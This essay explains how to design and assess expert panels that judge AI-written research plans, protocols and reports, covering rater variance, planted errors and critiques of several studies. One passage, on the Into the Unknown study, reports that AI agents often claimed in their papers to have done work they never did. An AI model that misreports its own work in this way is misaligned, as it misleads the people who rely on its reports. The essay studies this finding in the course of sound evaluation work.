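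Using the same group of raters throughout made the results less certain than using new groups. In one comparison with 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference between two simulated models was 0.019 with new groups and 0.045 with the same group. When the models were more alike, 25,000 ratings were enough to detect the difference with new groups, but 50,000 were not enough with the same group. A study that ignores who gave each rating can therefore overstate the certainty of its results.

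A second dataset consists of social media comments in batches of 20, with the same people rating every comment in a batch. Keeping raters together within batches meant that most measures required two to five times as many ratings.

The researchers also repeated the first analysis with a sample of five of the 123 raters. The p-values then followed much the same pattern as those for the social media comments, which also had about five raters each, and the researchers suggest that the small number of raters may explain the similarity. The simulated studies had up to 100 raters, but each was a copy of one of the five. Copies add no new opinions, so the simulation can't show how another five people would have voted, or that five raters are enough.

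All of these datasets contain lay judgments of whether something is unsafe, toxic or offensive. People legitimately differ about that, and the range of their opinions is part of what the researchers want to measure. Whether a protocol neutralizes leftover disinfectant is a question of fact, and trained microbiologists should differ less about it. The advice to use more than ten raters may therefore be too demanding for judging technical accuracy, though perhaps not for judging whether a research plan is worth carrying out. The basic problem with repeated raters applies in both cases.

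### Why more documents can't replace more experts

Suppose two systems answer the same requests and experts score both answers to each one. Let *K* be the number of experts and *N* the number of requests, with every expert scoring every answer. The variance of the average difference between the systems is then:

*p*/*K* + *q*/*N* + *u*/(*KN*)

Here *p* is how much experts vary in their overall preference for one system, *q* is how much the systems' relative quality varies from request to request, and *u* is the remaining variation. Adding requests shrinks the second and third terms but not *p*/*K*. An evaluator can drop *p*/*K* only when estimating what these particular experts think, rather than what experts in general think.

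The table uses the invented but plausible values *p* = 0.25, *q* = 0.5 and *u* = 1.6. A "judgment" is one expert's scores for both answers to a request. The formula changes slightly when experts score different requests, and the table accounts for this.

| Plan | Judgments | Standard error, for these experts only | Standard error, for experts in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 experts, all scoring the same 20 requests | 100 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
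| 5 experts, each scoring 20 different requests | 100 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 10 experts, each scoring 10 requests, with 2 experts per request | 100 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 20 experts, each scoring 5 different requests | 100 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 5 experts, all scoring the same 1,000 requests | 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

With five experts, spreading the work over more requests helps, as Riley and colleagues found, but the gain soon levels off. Going from 100 judgments to 5,000 gives an extremely precise estimate of how those five people judge, but only a slightly more precise estimate of how experts in general do. Ten experts making 100 judgments estimate the general view as precisely as five experts making 5,000.

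If five experts scored 1,000 requests, the 95% interval would still extend about 0.6 points in either direction. The five couldn't establish that experts in general prefer a system with a half-point lead, however many more requests they scored.

When each request goes to only one expert, the evaluator can't measure agreement on individual documents, and no second reader can catch a fault that the first one misses. The plan with ten experts, two per request, is a good compromise for comparing two systems. But if a laboratory is going to use the protocols, it's better to have all five experts read every one.

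## Whether high scores predict good outcomes

Adding experts or documents makes a panel's averages steadier, but only evidence from outside the panel can show whether the plans with high scores would work.

For a research plan, the best evidence is the result of carrying it out. For a literature review, evaluators can check the claims against their sources. For a technical report, other laboratories may repeat the work and confirm or contradict its findings, though this can take years. If none of these is possible, evaluators can ask the people who know the problem best, such as researchers who have spent months on the same question. Their verdict is still an opinion, but it is better informed than that of most panels.

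### Research ideas before and after the experiments

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 researchers with ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were for new ways to prompt a language model. The system generated 4,000 rough ideas on each of seven topics, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. The researchers and the system followed the same template. A model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and 79 reviewers scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing their source.

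The system's top-ranked ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, and the researchers' ideas averaged 4.84. The difference held whether the analysis counted each review, each idea or each reviewer once. The system's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that difference could be chance. Feasibility correlated only weakly with the reviewers' overall scores (0.10, compared with 0.85 for excitement).

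The researchers' ideas may not have been their best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of an idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the same team had 43 other researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the machine ideas. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them. They each spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a four-page paper. They could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the central method. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

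| Criterion | Human ideas: before → after | Change | Machine ideas: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

The machine ideas fell further on all four criteria, by more than chance would easily explain. They finished behind the human ideas on every criterion, but those final differences could be chance if each idea counts once. (They look more certain if all 181 reviews count separately, but reviews of the same paper aren't independent.)

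The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before the experiments, many reviewers scored methods on the assumption that they would work. Afterward they could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. One reviewer had liked a machine idea because native speakers would judge the results. The person who carried it out used an automated judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the paper for it. The same thing happened to five other machine ideas, but leaving out all six didn't remove the gap.

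Luck probably explains some of the fall too. The machine ideas that people carried out started with an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, compared with 5.48 for all 49 of the system's top-ranked ideas and 5.57 for 49 that one of the researchers picked by hand. The human ideas that people carried out started 0.27 points below the average for all the human ideas. New reviewers would probably score both groups closer to their averages. Even if both gaps were pure luck, though, they would account for only about 0.8 points of the 1.8-point difference between the two groups' changes in effectiveness.

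The "after" scores are also an imperfect measure of outcomes, because they are still expert opinions and depend on how well someone carried out the idea. People working on machine ideas spent 94 hours on average, and those working on human ideas spent 113, although reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good. The effectiveness score also changed from a prediction to a judgment of results. The study covers only prompting ideas, and its machine ideas came from a model that is now old, so the size of the gap may not apply to current systems.

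Group averages don't show whether the reviewers could pick out the better ideas within each group. The correlations between an idea's earlier and later scores ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, depending on the criterion and the source. Noise in the scores would weaken any correlation, and a reanalysis put the reliability of the original novelty scores at only 0.42. If the later scores had a reliability of 0.7, even perfect foresight would produce a correlation of only about √(0.42 × 0.7) = 0.54. For the 24 machine ideas, the novelty correlation was −0.02, with a 95% interval from about −0.42 to 0.39. The whole interval is below 0.54, which is evidence against perfect foresight, but the reviewers could still have had a moderate ability to predict which ideas would turn out well.

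### Requirements written in advance

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-up studies to their own papers and describe what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 turned their answers into detailed requirements, which the scientists then edited. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups. None of the 135 resulting papers met every requirement, and 114 failed the requirements on integrity, often by claiming work the agent never did.

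To check the requirements, the researchers gave scientists three anonymous machine-written papers on the scientists' own research question. The scientists commented on each paper's major weaknesses, whether it met its goal, and how it compared with their original paper. The researchers then counted how many of these points the requirements covered and how often an automated judge using the requirements reached the same verdict as the scientists.

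| Subject of the scientists' points | Points made | Covered by the requirements | Judge reached the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 55 | 35 |

(The counts follow from the study's pooled percentages. Averaged paper by paper, the requirements covered 97% of major weaknesses, and the judge agreed with the scientists on 80% of those.)

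This is good evidence that scientists can write down most of their objections before they read a paper, but weaker evidence that the requirements measure quality. The same scientist shaped the requirements and later named the weaknesses, so another specialist might have found different weaknesses. Some requirements were also very broad. For example, the requirement that a paper be "a journal-quality contribution in structure and prose" covers almost any complaint about the writing.

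The comparison also didn't measure how often the judge found a fault where the scientist saw none, because it started from the scientists' criticisms. A judge that marked every requirement as unmet could therefore have scored close to 100%.

The judge did worst on scientific quality and impact, matching only 35 of the 73 points. In one case, a scientist objected that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The judge gave the paper a high mark because the paper compared its method with several earlier ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that judging scientific merit still requires experts.

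### Authors who already know the answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions that researchers had studied but not yet published on. One was about controlling a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a conference paper on each. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version, giving one a 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other a 1 ("strong reject").

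These reviewers noticed things that an ordinary panel might have missed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, recognized that its supposedly new test was either an existing method or part of another. Nguyen also knew from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, which supported some of the agent's results. But a few failures don't prove the agent's broader conclusion that no such signal could work.

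However, both reviewers had spent months on their own solutions, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had co-authored the evaluation. Several of the evaluation's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The other reviewer, David Africa, wrote in a side note that the agent's paper "misses the point of our paper". Africa was partly complaining that the agent took a different approach, but also wrote that the comment wouldn't belong in a real review.

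The rejections are convincing mainly because readers can check many of the objections without trusting the reviewers. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and one drew a general conclusion from a handful of failed attempts. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance either, and it raised many of the same problems. The exact scores are less certain, because bias could easily turn a 3 into a 2, though probably not a 5 into a 1. To measure the bias, the researchers could have had the authors review another human team's attempt at the same question, without telling them who wrote which paper.

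Reviewers with no stake wouldn't have settled the matter. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in which the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The results implied that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

### Polish, length and suspected authorship

A score can also be misleading if it reflects how a document is written. Si and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewriting every proposal in one style. In a small test, experts who read the rewritten proposals identified the source correctly only half the time, no better than guessing. But the machine ideas were still longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902 for the human ones, so the study can't show whether the extra detail raised their novelty scores.

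In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues had four physicists and astronomers score 32 one-page research plans, 8 written by researchers and 24 by models from 2025. The two groups received almost identical average scores, 3.52 and 3.51 out of 5, even though the reviewers correctly identified 72% of the human plans and 79% of the machine plans. One clue they mentioned was that a plan looked "too clean".

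These suspicions may have affected the scores even though the averages were equal. The machine plans might have scored higher if nobody had suspected a machine, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this. The reviewers also had to guess who wrote each plan before scoring it, which may have made authorship more important to them.

In an experiment described in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people revised machine-written abstracts, and some of them knew that AI had written the text. Those who knew found the abstracts slightly less readable than the others did (p = 0.06). Reviewers later accepted 77% of their revised versions, compared with 71% of the others' (p = 0.08). Both differences could be due to chance, and the participants were editing the abstracts, not judging their technical quality. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six automated reviewers gave papers lower scores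 on average when a statement said that AI had done all the work, though human experts might react differently.

None of these studies isolates the effect of polish, length or suspected authorship on an expert's score. A five-person panel could test polish with little extra work. The evaluator would prepare a plain and a polished version of each of the 20 coated-steel protocols, with identical technical content. Each rater would read one version of each protocol, ten plain and ten polished in all, and every protocol would have readers for both versions. If the residual variance were 0.8, as in the six-document example, the estimated average effect of polish would have a standard error of about 0.18 points. A half-point effect would therefore be clearly detectable, at least for those five raters.

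### How many planted errors reviewers find

Planted errors provide a known answer even when the document as a whole has none. The specialists in *DeepFact* often got such tests wrong, though they were checking one claim at a time. Finding an error in a full document may be harder, because nobody tells the reviewer which sentence to check.

Two recent studies planted errors in full papers, but tested AI reviewers rather than experts. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) added 100 errors to ten psychology papers. Individual systems caught 30 to 71 of them, and together they caught 93. For the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in citations, numbers, mathematics and general content, and varied how subtle they were. The best systems caught about 71% of the errors in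 astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers.

These rates can't be used as estimates of experts' rates, but the methods would work for a panel. An evaluator should plant several types of error, including omissions, since a missing control is often more serious than a wrong number. The evaluator should also check whether the other faults raters report are real, because a rater who objects to everything would catch every planted error.

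Judges can agree that a mistake is real but disagree about how serious it is. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers examined 316 suspected mistakes that an AI checker had found in 60 published AI papers, and confirmed 263 of them. The checker rated 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive and the researchers rated 86 as substantive, but only 62 were on both lists.

### Three cheap checks for the coated-steel panel

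Few evaluators can afford to carry out every plan. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, each person who carried out an idea earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $114,000 for all 43 people. Three cheaper checks would cost the coated-steel panel about $1,300, on top of the $6,000 for the ratings.

The first is to add two protocols with planted errors, which would cost $600 in raters' time. The evaluator could plant three faults in each of two sound protocols, such as a missing bare-steel comparison, too few starting bacteria, or a citation to a paper that found something else. The missing neutralization step wouldn't be a good choice, because the raters already had to find it during screening. A specialist outside the panel should confirm that each change is a real fault. If all five raters miss several of the faults, they probably share a blind spot. If they notice a missing control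 but still give a 4 for experimental design, they aren't using the anchors.

Having the panel also rate a protocol of known quality would cost another $300. This could be a protocol that the raters haven't seen and that two testing laboratories have run with matching results, reformatted to look like the others. If the panel gives it an overall score of 2, the raters are probably too harsh, and a score of 2 doesn't show that a model's protocol is unusable. Smaller differences mean little with only five raters.

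The third check is to verify a random sample of claims. An assistant could check three from each of the 20 protocols against their sources, excluding the ten marked statements that the raters already check. At ten minutes a claim and $40 an hour, this would cost $400. If 6 of the 60 claims were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 4% and 21%. Three claims are too few to judge one protocol, but the evaluator can compare the ten protocols that scored highest for accuracy with the ten that scored lowest. If the high-scoring group has as many wrong claims as the low-scoring group, the evaluator should check more claims before relying on the accuracy scores.

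## Checking a published panel: five cases

Planted errors and reference protocols help an evaluator who is still running a panel. Someone reading a finished study has only what the researchers published. It helps to work out what the study claims and who did the rating before looking at any statistics, because a precise number can answer the wrong question. A sensible order is:

1. What is the claim? Evidence that one system beats another doesn't show that its documents are good enough to use.
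2. Who rated the documents? The raters' knowledge of the subject matters, and so do their ties to the developer.
3. What did the researchers ask the raters to do? Scoring a document, choosing between two documents and approving someone else's score are different tasks.
4. How many raters scored each document? A study with 50 raters may have only one or two per document.
5. Which statistic did the researchers use? It may describe one rater or an average, and it may measure agreement when the claim is about quality.
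6. How large is the difference beside the disagreement? The interval around the difference is the best guide.
7. Whom does the result cover? Five raters and one task may represent very little beyond themselves.

### A small difference between two groups of plans

*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, help models plan medical research. All 13 authors work for AIPOCH, the company behind the skills.

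Six models each planned how to use public data on gene activity to predict which lung cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy, a treatment that helps the immune system attack cancer. They produced 9 plans without the skills and 12 with them. Two experts, who didn't know which plans were made with the skills, scored all 21 from 1 to 7. The plans made with the skills averaged 5.50 for overall quality and the others 5.11, a difference of 0.39 with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.90.

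The two experts' scores for the same output differed by 0.67 points on average. The ICC was −0.15 for one expert and −0.36 for the average of both, so the scores give no evidence that the experts could tell better outputs from worse ones. Yao and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including a poor scoring form, too little training and outputs that were too similar.

They also call the study exploratory and warn that the difference of 0.39 is smaller than the experts' disagreement of 0.67. The warning is sensible, but the comparison isn't quite the right test, because 0.67 is the gap between two scores for a single output and 0.39 is the gap between averages of many scores. With 1,000 outputs in each group, a difference of 0.39 would be convincing for these two experts even if they still disagreed by 0.67 on each output. The difference isn't convincing here because, with 21 outputs, the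 interval includes zero. That interval also treats the outputs as independent, although they came from only six models.

Another result from the same study is easy to overinterpret. The difference in methodological quality was 0.47, and its interval (0.12 to 0.95) excludes zero. But the single-expert ICC for those scores was only 0.02. Methodological quality was also one of five measures, and the researchers note that they did not adjust for multiple testing.

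Four people with some biomedical background but no special expertise in the task also rated the outputs, two per output. The table shows how much higher each model scored with the skills.

| Model | Outputs without skills | Outputs with skills | Gain with experts | Gain with non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 2 | +1.25 | +0.23 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1 | 2 | +0.50 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 2 | 2 | +0.25 | +0.13 |
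| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2 | 2 | +0.25 | +0.30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 2 | 0.00 | +1.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 2 | −0.25 | −0.38 |

If each model counts equally, the average gain with experts is 0.33, and an interval based on the six models runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. Without GPT-5.4, the average falls to 0.15. The average gain with non-experts is 0.30, but it falls to 0.02 without Kimi K2.6.

The researchers suggest that the skills made Kimi's outputs clearer and better organized, which impressed the non-experts, without fixing the faults that mattered to the experts. That is plausible, and it fits the general worry that polish can fool people outside a field. But the comparison depends on a single output without skills, which two non-experts rated. The non-experts didn't all rate the same outputs, so two severe raters could have produced much of the gap. The gap is also the largest of the table's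 12 differences, and the largest of 12 noisy differences will usually look striking.

The study covers one task in one disease. The outputs with skills also came from an agent platform, OpenClaw, which may have caused some of the difference. Nobody checked whether the proposed genes would predict anything. The ethics statement describes the rating as "an internal document-evaluation process", which leaves it unclear whether the raters worked for the company. The skills may well help, but this study is only weak evidence that they do.

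### Raters who agree that a text is bad

In *Assessing the power of AI*, Sivaramakrishnan, Almuqahwi and colleagues (2025) had five dental professionals rate patient leaflets. Four models each wrote about four topics, such as what to do after having a tooth removed. The raters used PEMAT, an established tool that gives one percentage for how understandable a text is and another for how clearly it tells readers what to do. A score of 70% counts as good enough on either measure.

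Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.89 for the leaflets written by Llama 3.1 and from 0.52 to 0.69 for those written by ChatGPT-4.0. The researchers concluded that Llama "emerged as the most reliable model".

This is a mistake, because kappa measures how closely the raters agreed, and five raters agree perfectly if they all find a leaflet confusing. Llama's leaflet about tooth removal scored 49% for understandability, while ChatGPT's scored 61%. Gemini's leaflets had the second-highest agreement overall, but one of them scored 48% for understandability, the lowest on its topic.

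Kappa can even be higher for the worse of two texts. Suppose two raters use a yes-or-no checklist on two leaflets and agree on 90% of the items for each. If each rater finds that a leaflet meets half the items, they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.80. If each finds that it meets three-quarters of them, chance agreement is 62.5% and kappa is 0.73. This effect is too small to explain the gap between Llama and ChatGPT, but it would mislead anyone who read kappa as a measure of quality.

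Llama's leaflets may have had more obvious faults. They were also shorter, at under 470 words each versus at least 505 for ChatGPT's, which may have left less to disagree about.

The researchers could have tested a model's reliability, in the sense of consistency, by asking it for the same leaflet several times and comparing the scores. They would have needed ratings of accuracy, which PEMAT doesn't measure, to find out whether patients can rely on it.

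One useful result of the study is that none of the 16 leaflets scored above 70% on both measures. The researchers note that they tested only four topics and deliberately used simple prompts, as many ordinary users would. More detailed prompts might have produced better leaflets.

### Approving a score instead of giving one

In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe DualGraph, a system that searches the web and writes long research reports. They measured the quality of its reports mainly with automated judges, and used a panel to check one of those judges.

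The panel, five people "with research experience", looked at ten reports, five by DualGraph and five by OpenAI's Deep Research. For each of 254 criteria, they saw the judge's score and reasoning, then marked them "reasonable" or "unreasonable". They chose "reasonable" 1,238 times out of 1,270 (97.5%), and all five did so for 225 criteria. Agreement among the five, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.95. The researchers call this "strong evidence" that the judge is reliable.

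But accepting a score is much easier than arriving at the same one. Suppose the judge gives a report 7 out of 10 for depth, and the five raters would have given it 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. All five might still accept the 7 as reasonable, which would make the approval rate 100% even though only one would have chosen that score.

Seeing the verdict first can also change what a rater notices, because the judge's reasoning draws attention to the passages it mentions. To find something the judge missed, the rater has to go back through a long report, and may not do that all 254 times.

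A judge can give reasonable scores and still rank two systems in the wrong order. On the study's main benchmark, DualGraph scored 53.08 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research scored 52.54. A slight preference for one system's style could easily reverse that order, even if its effect on any single criterion were too small for anyone to object to.

The AC1 of 0.95 is high because the raters nearly always approved, but they hardly agreed about which scores were wrong. The panel made only 32 objections, spread over 29 criteria. At least 26 of those criteria therefore drew an objection from just one rater, and at most one drew objections from a majority. Fleiss' kappa, calculated from these counts, is between 0.02 and 0.07.

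Perhaps none of the scores was badly wrong and the objections were matters of taste, or perhaps many were wrong and the raters noticed only a few. Shi and colleagues could have distinguished the two by replacing 25 of the judge's scores with clearly wrong ones, each with plausible reasoning, and counting how many the raters caught.

The check has some value, since a judge that scored at random would probably have failed it. But it can't show that people would have given similar scores on their own.

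*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) uses a better method. Four automated judges score 70 research proposals from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and the researchers compare the results with the combined judgment of a human panel. They also measure how well individual reviewers agree with the panel, so that the automated judges can be compared with human reviewers. For a fair comparison, the researchers have to leave each reviewer's own scores out of the panel's when they test that reviewer, because otherwise the reviewer is partly being compared with themselves.

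### Raters who had used the system

In *COWRITER*, Amar, Lieber and colleagues (2026) tested CoWriter, a writing assistant that guides people through planning, drafting and revising, and keeps asking for their own ideas. Fourteen graduate students each wrote two blog posts of 750 to 1,000 words, one with CoWriter and one with a more ordinary assistant built on the same model.

Five raters then compared 30 pairs of posts. Each pair had one post from each assistant on the same topic, and the raters answered 19 questions, such as which post was more enjoyable to read. They generally preferred the posts written with CoWriter, especially for linguistic fluency and interest.

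Three of the five raters had also taken part in the writing study. The researchers avoided the most obvious conflict of interest by not letting them rate any pair that contained one of their own posts.

The three judges weren't outsiders, though. They had used both assistants, so they might have recognized CoWriter's influence from the personal stories it encouraged. They may also have wanted it to win, since 11 of the 14 participants said they would choose it for their next writing task and only one preferred the other assistant. Each judge had also spent about an hour writing on two of the study's four topics, and may have favored posts that took an approach like their own.

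These three supplied more than half of the ratings. Each post could appear in no more than four pairs, so the rule excluded each participant from at most eight pairs. The three must therefore have made at least 66 comparisons in total, while the two outsiders made 60.

The study's scores average the ratings from everyone who rated a pair. A simple check would be to recalculate the results from the two outsiders' ratings alone, since they rated all 30 pairs. If the outsiders liked CoWriter's posts just as much, the participants' experience in the study probably had little effect on the scores. Three automated judges also tended to prefer CoWriter's posts, which is somewhat reassuring because they hadn't taken part in the study.

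The 30 pairs also contain less information than 30 separate tests would. The participants wrote only 28 posts, so each post appeared in about two pairs on average, and one excellent post could have won several comparisons.

Amar and colleagues acknowledge that they drew all their participants from universities, tested few topics and used only one underlying model. Ordinary readers are suitable judges of a blog post for a general audience, but the result provides little evidence about technical documents, where a personal story rarely helps. A panel judging laboratory protocols should leave out anyone who used the system during the study, even if none of their own protocols are being rated.

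### A judge that seems to match the experts

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding promising research ideas that existing researchers are unlikely to think of. An automated system ran experiments on ideas from this method and three others, and wrote a report on each. GPT-5.5 then compared the reports two at a time.

To check this judge, the researchers paid 50 people with advanced degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each expert compared one of ten pairs of reports, without knowing which methods had produced them. Five experts judged each pair. Unlike the DualGraph raters, these experts made their own choices.

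| Comparison | Same choice |
|---|---|
| The judge and an individual expert | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Two experts who read the same pair | 58 of 100 (58%) |
| The judge and the majority of five experts | 8 of 10 |

On these ten pairs, the judge predicted an individual expert's choice at least as well as another expert did. Both percentages measure agreement with a single person, which makes the comparison fair in one important way. Comparing the judge with a panel's average would have given it an advantage.

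However, the experts agreed with each other only weakly, so a judge needs to do only slightly better than the 50% agreement expected from guessing to look like an expert. If the experts had been guessing, any judge would have matched them about half the time, and a 68% result would have been luck. Experts who guessed would reach at least 58% agreement about 9% of the time.

Weak agreement among the experts also limits how often even an excellent judge can match them. Only two patterns of votes fit all three figures in the table. Either the experts were unanimous on three pairs and split three to two on seven, or they were unanimous on one, split four to one on six, and split three to two on three. A judge that always sided with the majority would therefore have matched only 72% of the individual votes under the first pattern, or 76% under the second.

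The 95% interval for the judge's 68% agreement with individual experts runs from 54% to 80%, which is too wide to distinguish a judge that is always right from one that is right only 60% of the time. If one report in each pair is really better, then by the earlier formula, 58% agreement between experts implies that each expert is right 70% of the time. A judge that was always right would then agree with individual experts 70% of the time, and one that was right 60% of the time would agree with them 54% of the time.

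Matching the majority on 8 of 10 pairs is equally inconclusive. The 95% interval runs from 44% to 97%, and coin flips would match at least 8 about 5% of the time. Adding pairs would help more than adding experts to the same ten pairs. Narrowing the interval for the 68% figure to about five points either way would require roughly 70 pairs with five experts each.

This matters because most of the study's evidence about quality comes from automated judges. GPT-5.5 ranked the new method's reports highest on average, but when ten other experts rated the original ideas directly, the new method and Claude Opus 4.7 tied at 4.03 out of 5. The study also used GPT-5.5 to compare short descriptions of ideas, partly on how unlikely researchers were to propose them. The 50 experts compared only finished reports, so their choices don't show whether GPT-5.5 can make that kind of comparison.

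Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that their human study is small. They also disclose that two of them co-founded Tiptree, which funded the work and develops commercial tools for finding research ideas.

### TASTE sets a higher bar

Other researchers agree with an estimated 77% of the answers on TASTE, the test of 92 choices between AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5, the best model when Baig and colleagues published the test in August 2026, matched 60% of them.

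One judge scored 68% and looks as good as an expert because the human figure was 58%, while another scored 60% and looks much worse because the human figure was 77%. Most of that contrast comes from the human figures. The two models' scores are hard to tell apart, since Fable 5's has a margin of error of about 10 points. The tasks also differ, because a finished report contains results, unlike a proposal.

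The TASTE comparison isn't like for like either. The models were given both proposals together, but the human estimate uses a score from a randomly chosen researcher for each proposal, so the two scores may come from people with different standards. This probably makes the human figure lower than it would be if one person compared both. Fable 5's 60% may also understate what it could do, because, according to a commenter on the forum post by Baig and colleagues, it used little computation and couldn't search the web.

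Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, agreeing with 69% of the answers. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, though 18 pairs are too few for the exact figure to mean much. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same prompt, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

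Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol are among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on this test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang reports that newer models did no better when she reran the test in November 2026. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so a score a little under 50% doesn't show that a model's judgment is worse than guessing. But the results do show that an evaluator can't assume a newer model will be a better judge, so the evaluator should check against a panel again each time the model changes.

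### What to report

Readers could answer many of the questions about these five studies if the researchers had published a little more detail. A report on a panel should include:

- every rater's private score for every document, with a code for each rater, so that readers can compare groups such as participants and outsiders
- the form of the ICC in words, such as "agreement, average of five raters", and its 95% interval
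- the full instructions and scoring form, including whether raters saw anyone else's score before giving their own
- the time each rater spent on each document
- any documents, raters or individual ratings that the researchers excluded, and why
- the raters' pay, any use they had made of the system, and both the raters' and the researchers' ties to its developer
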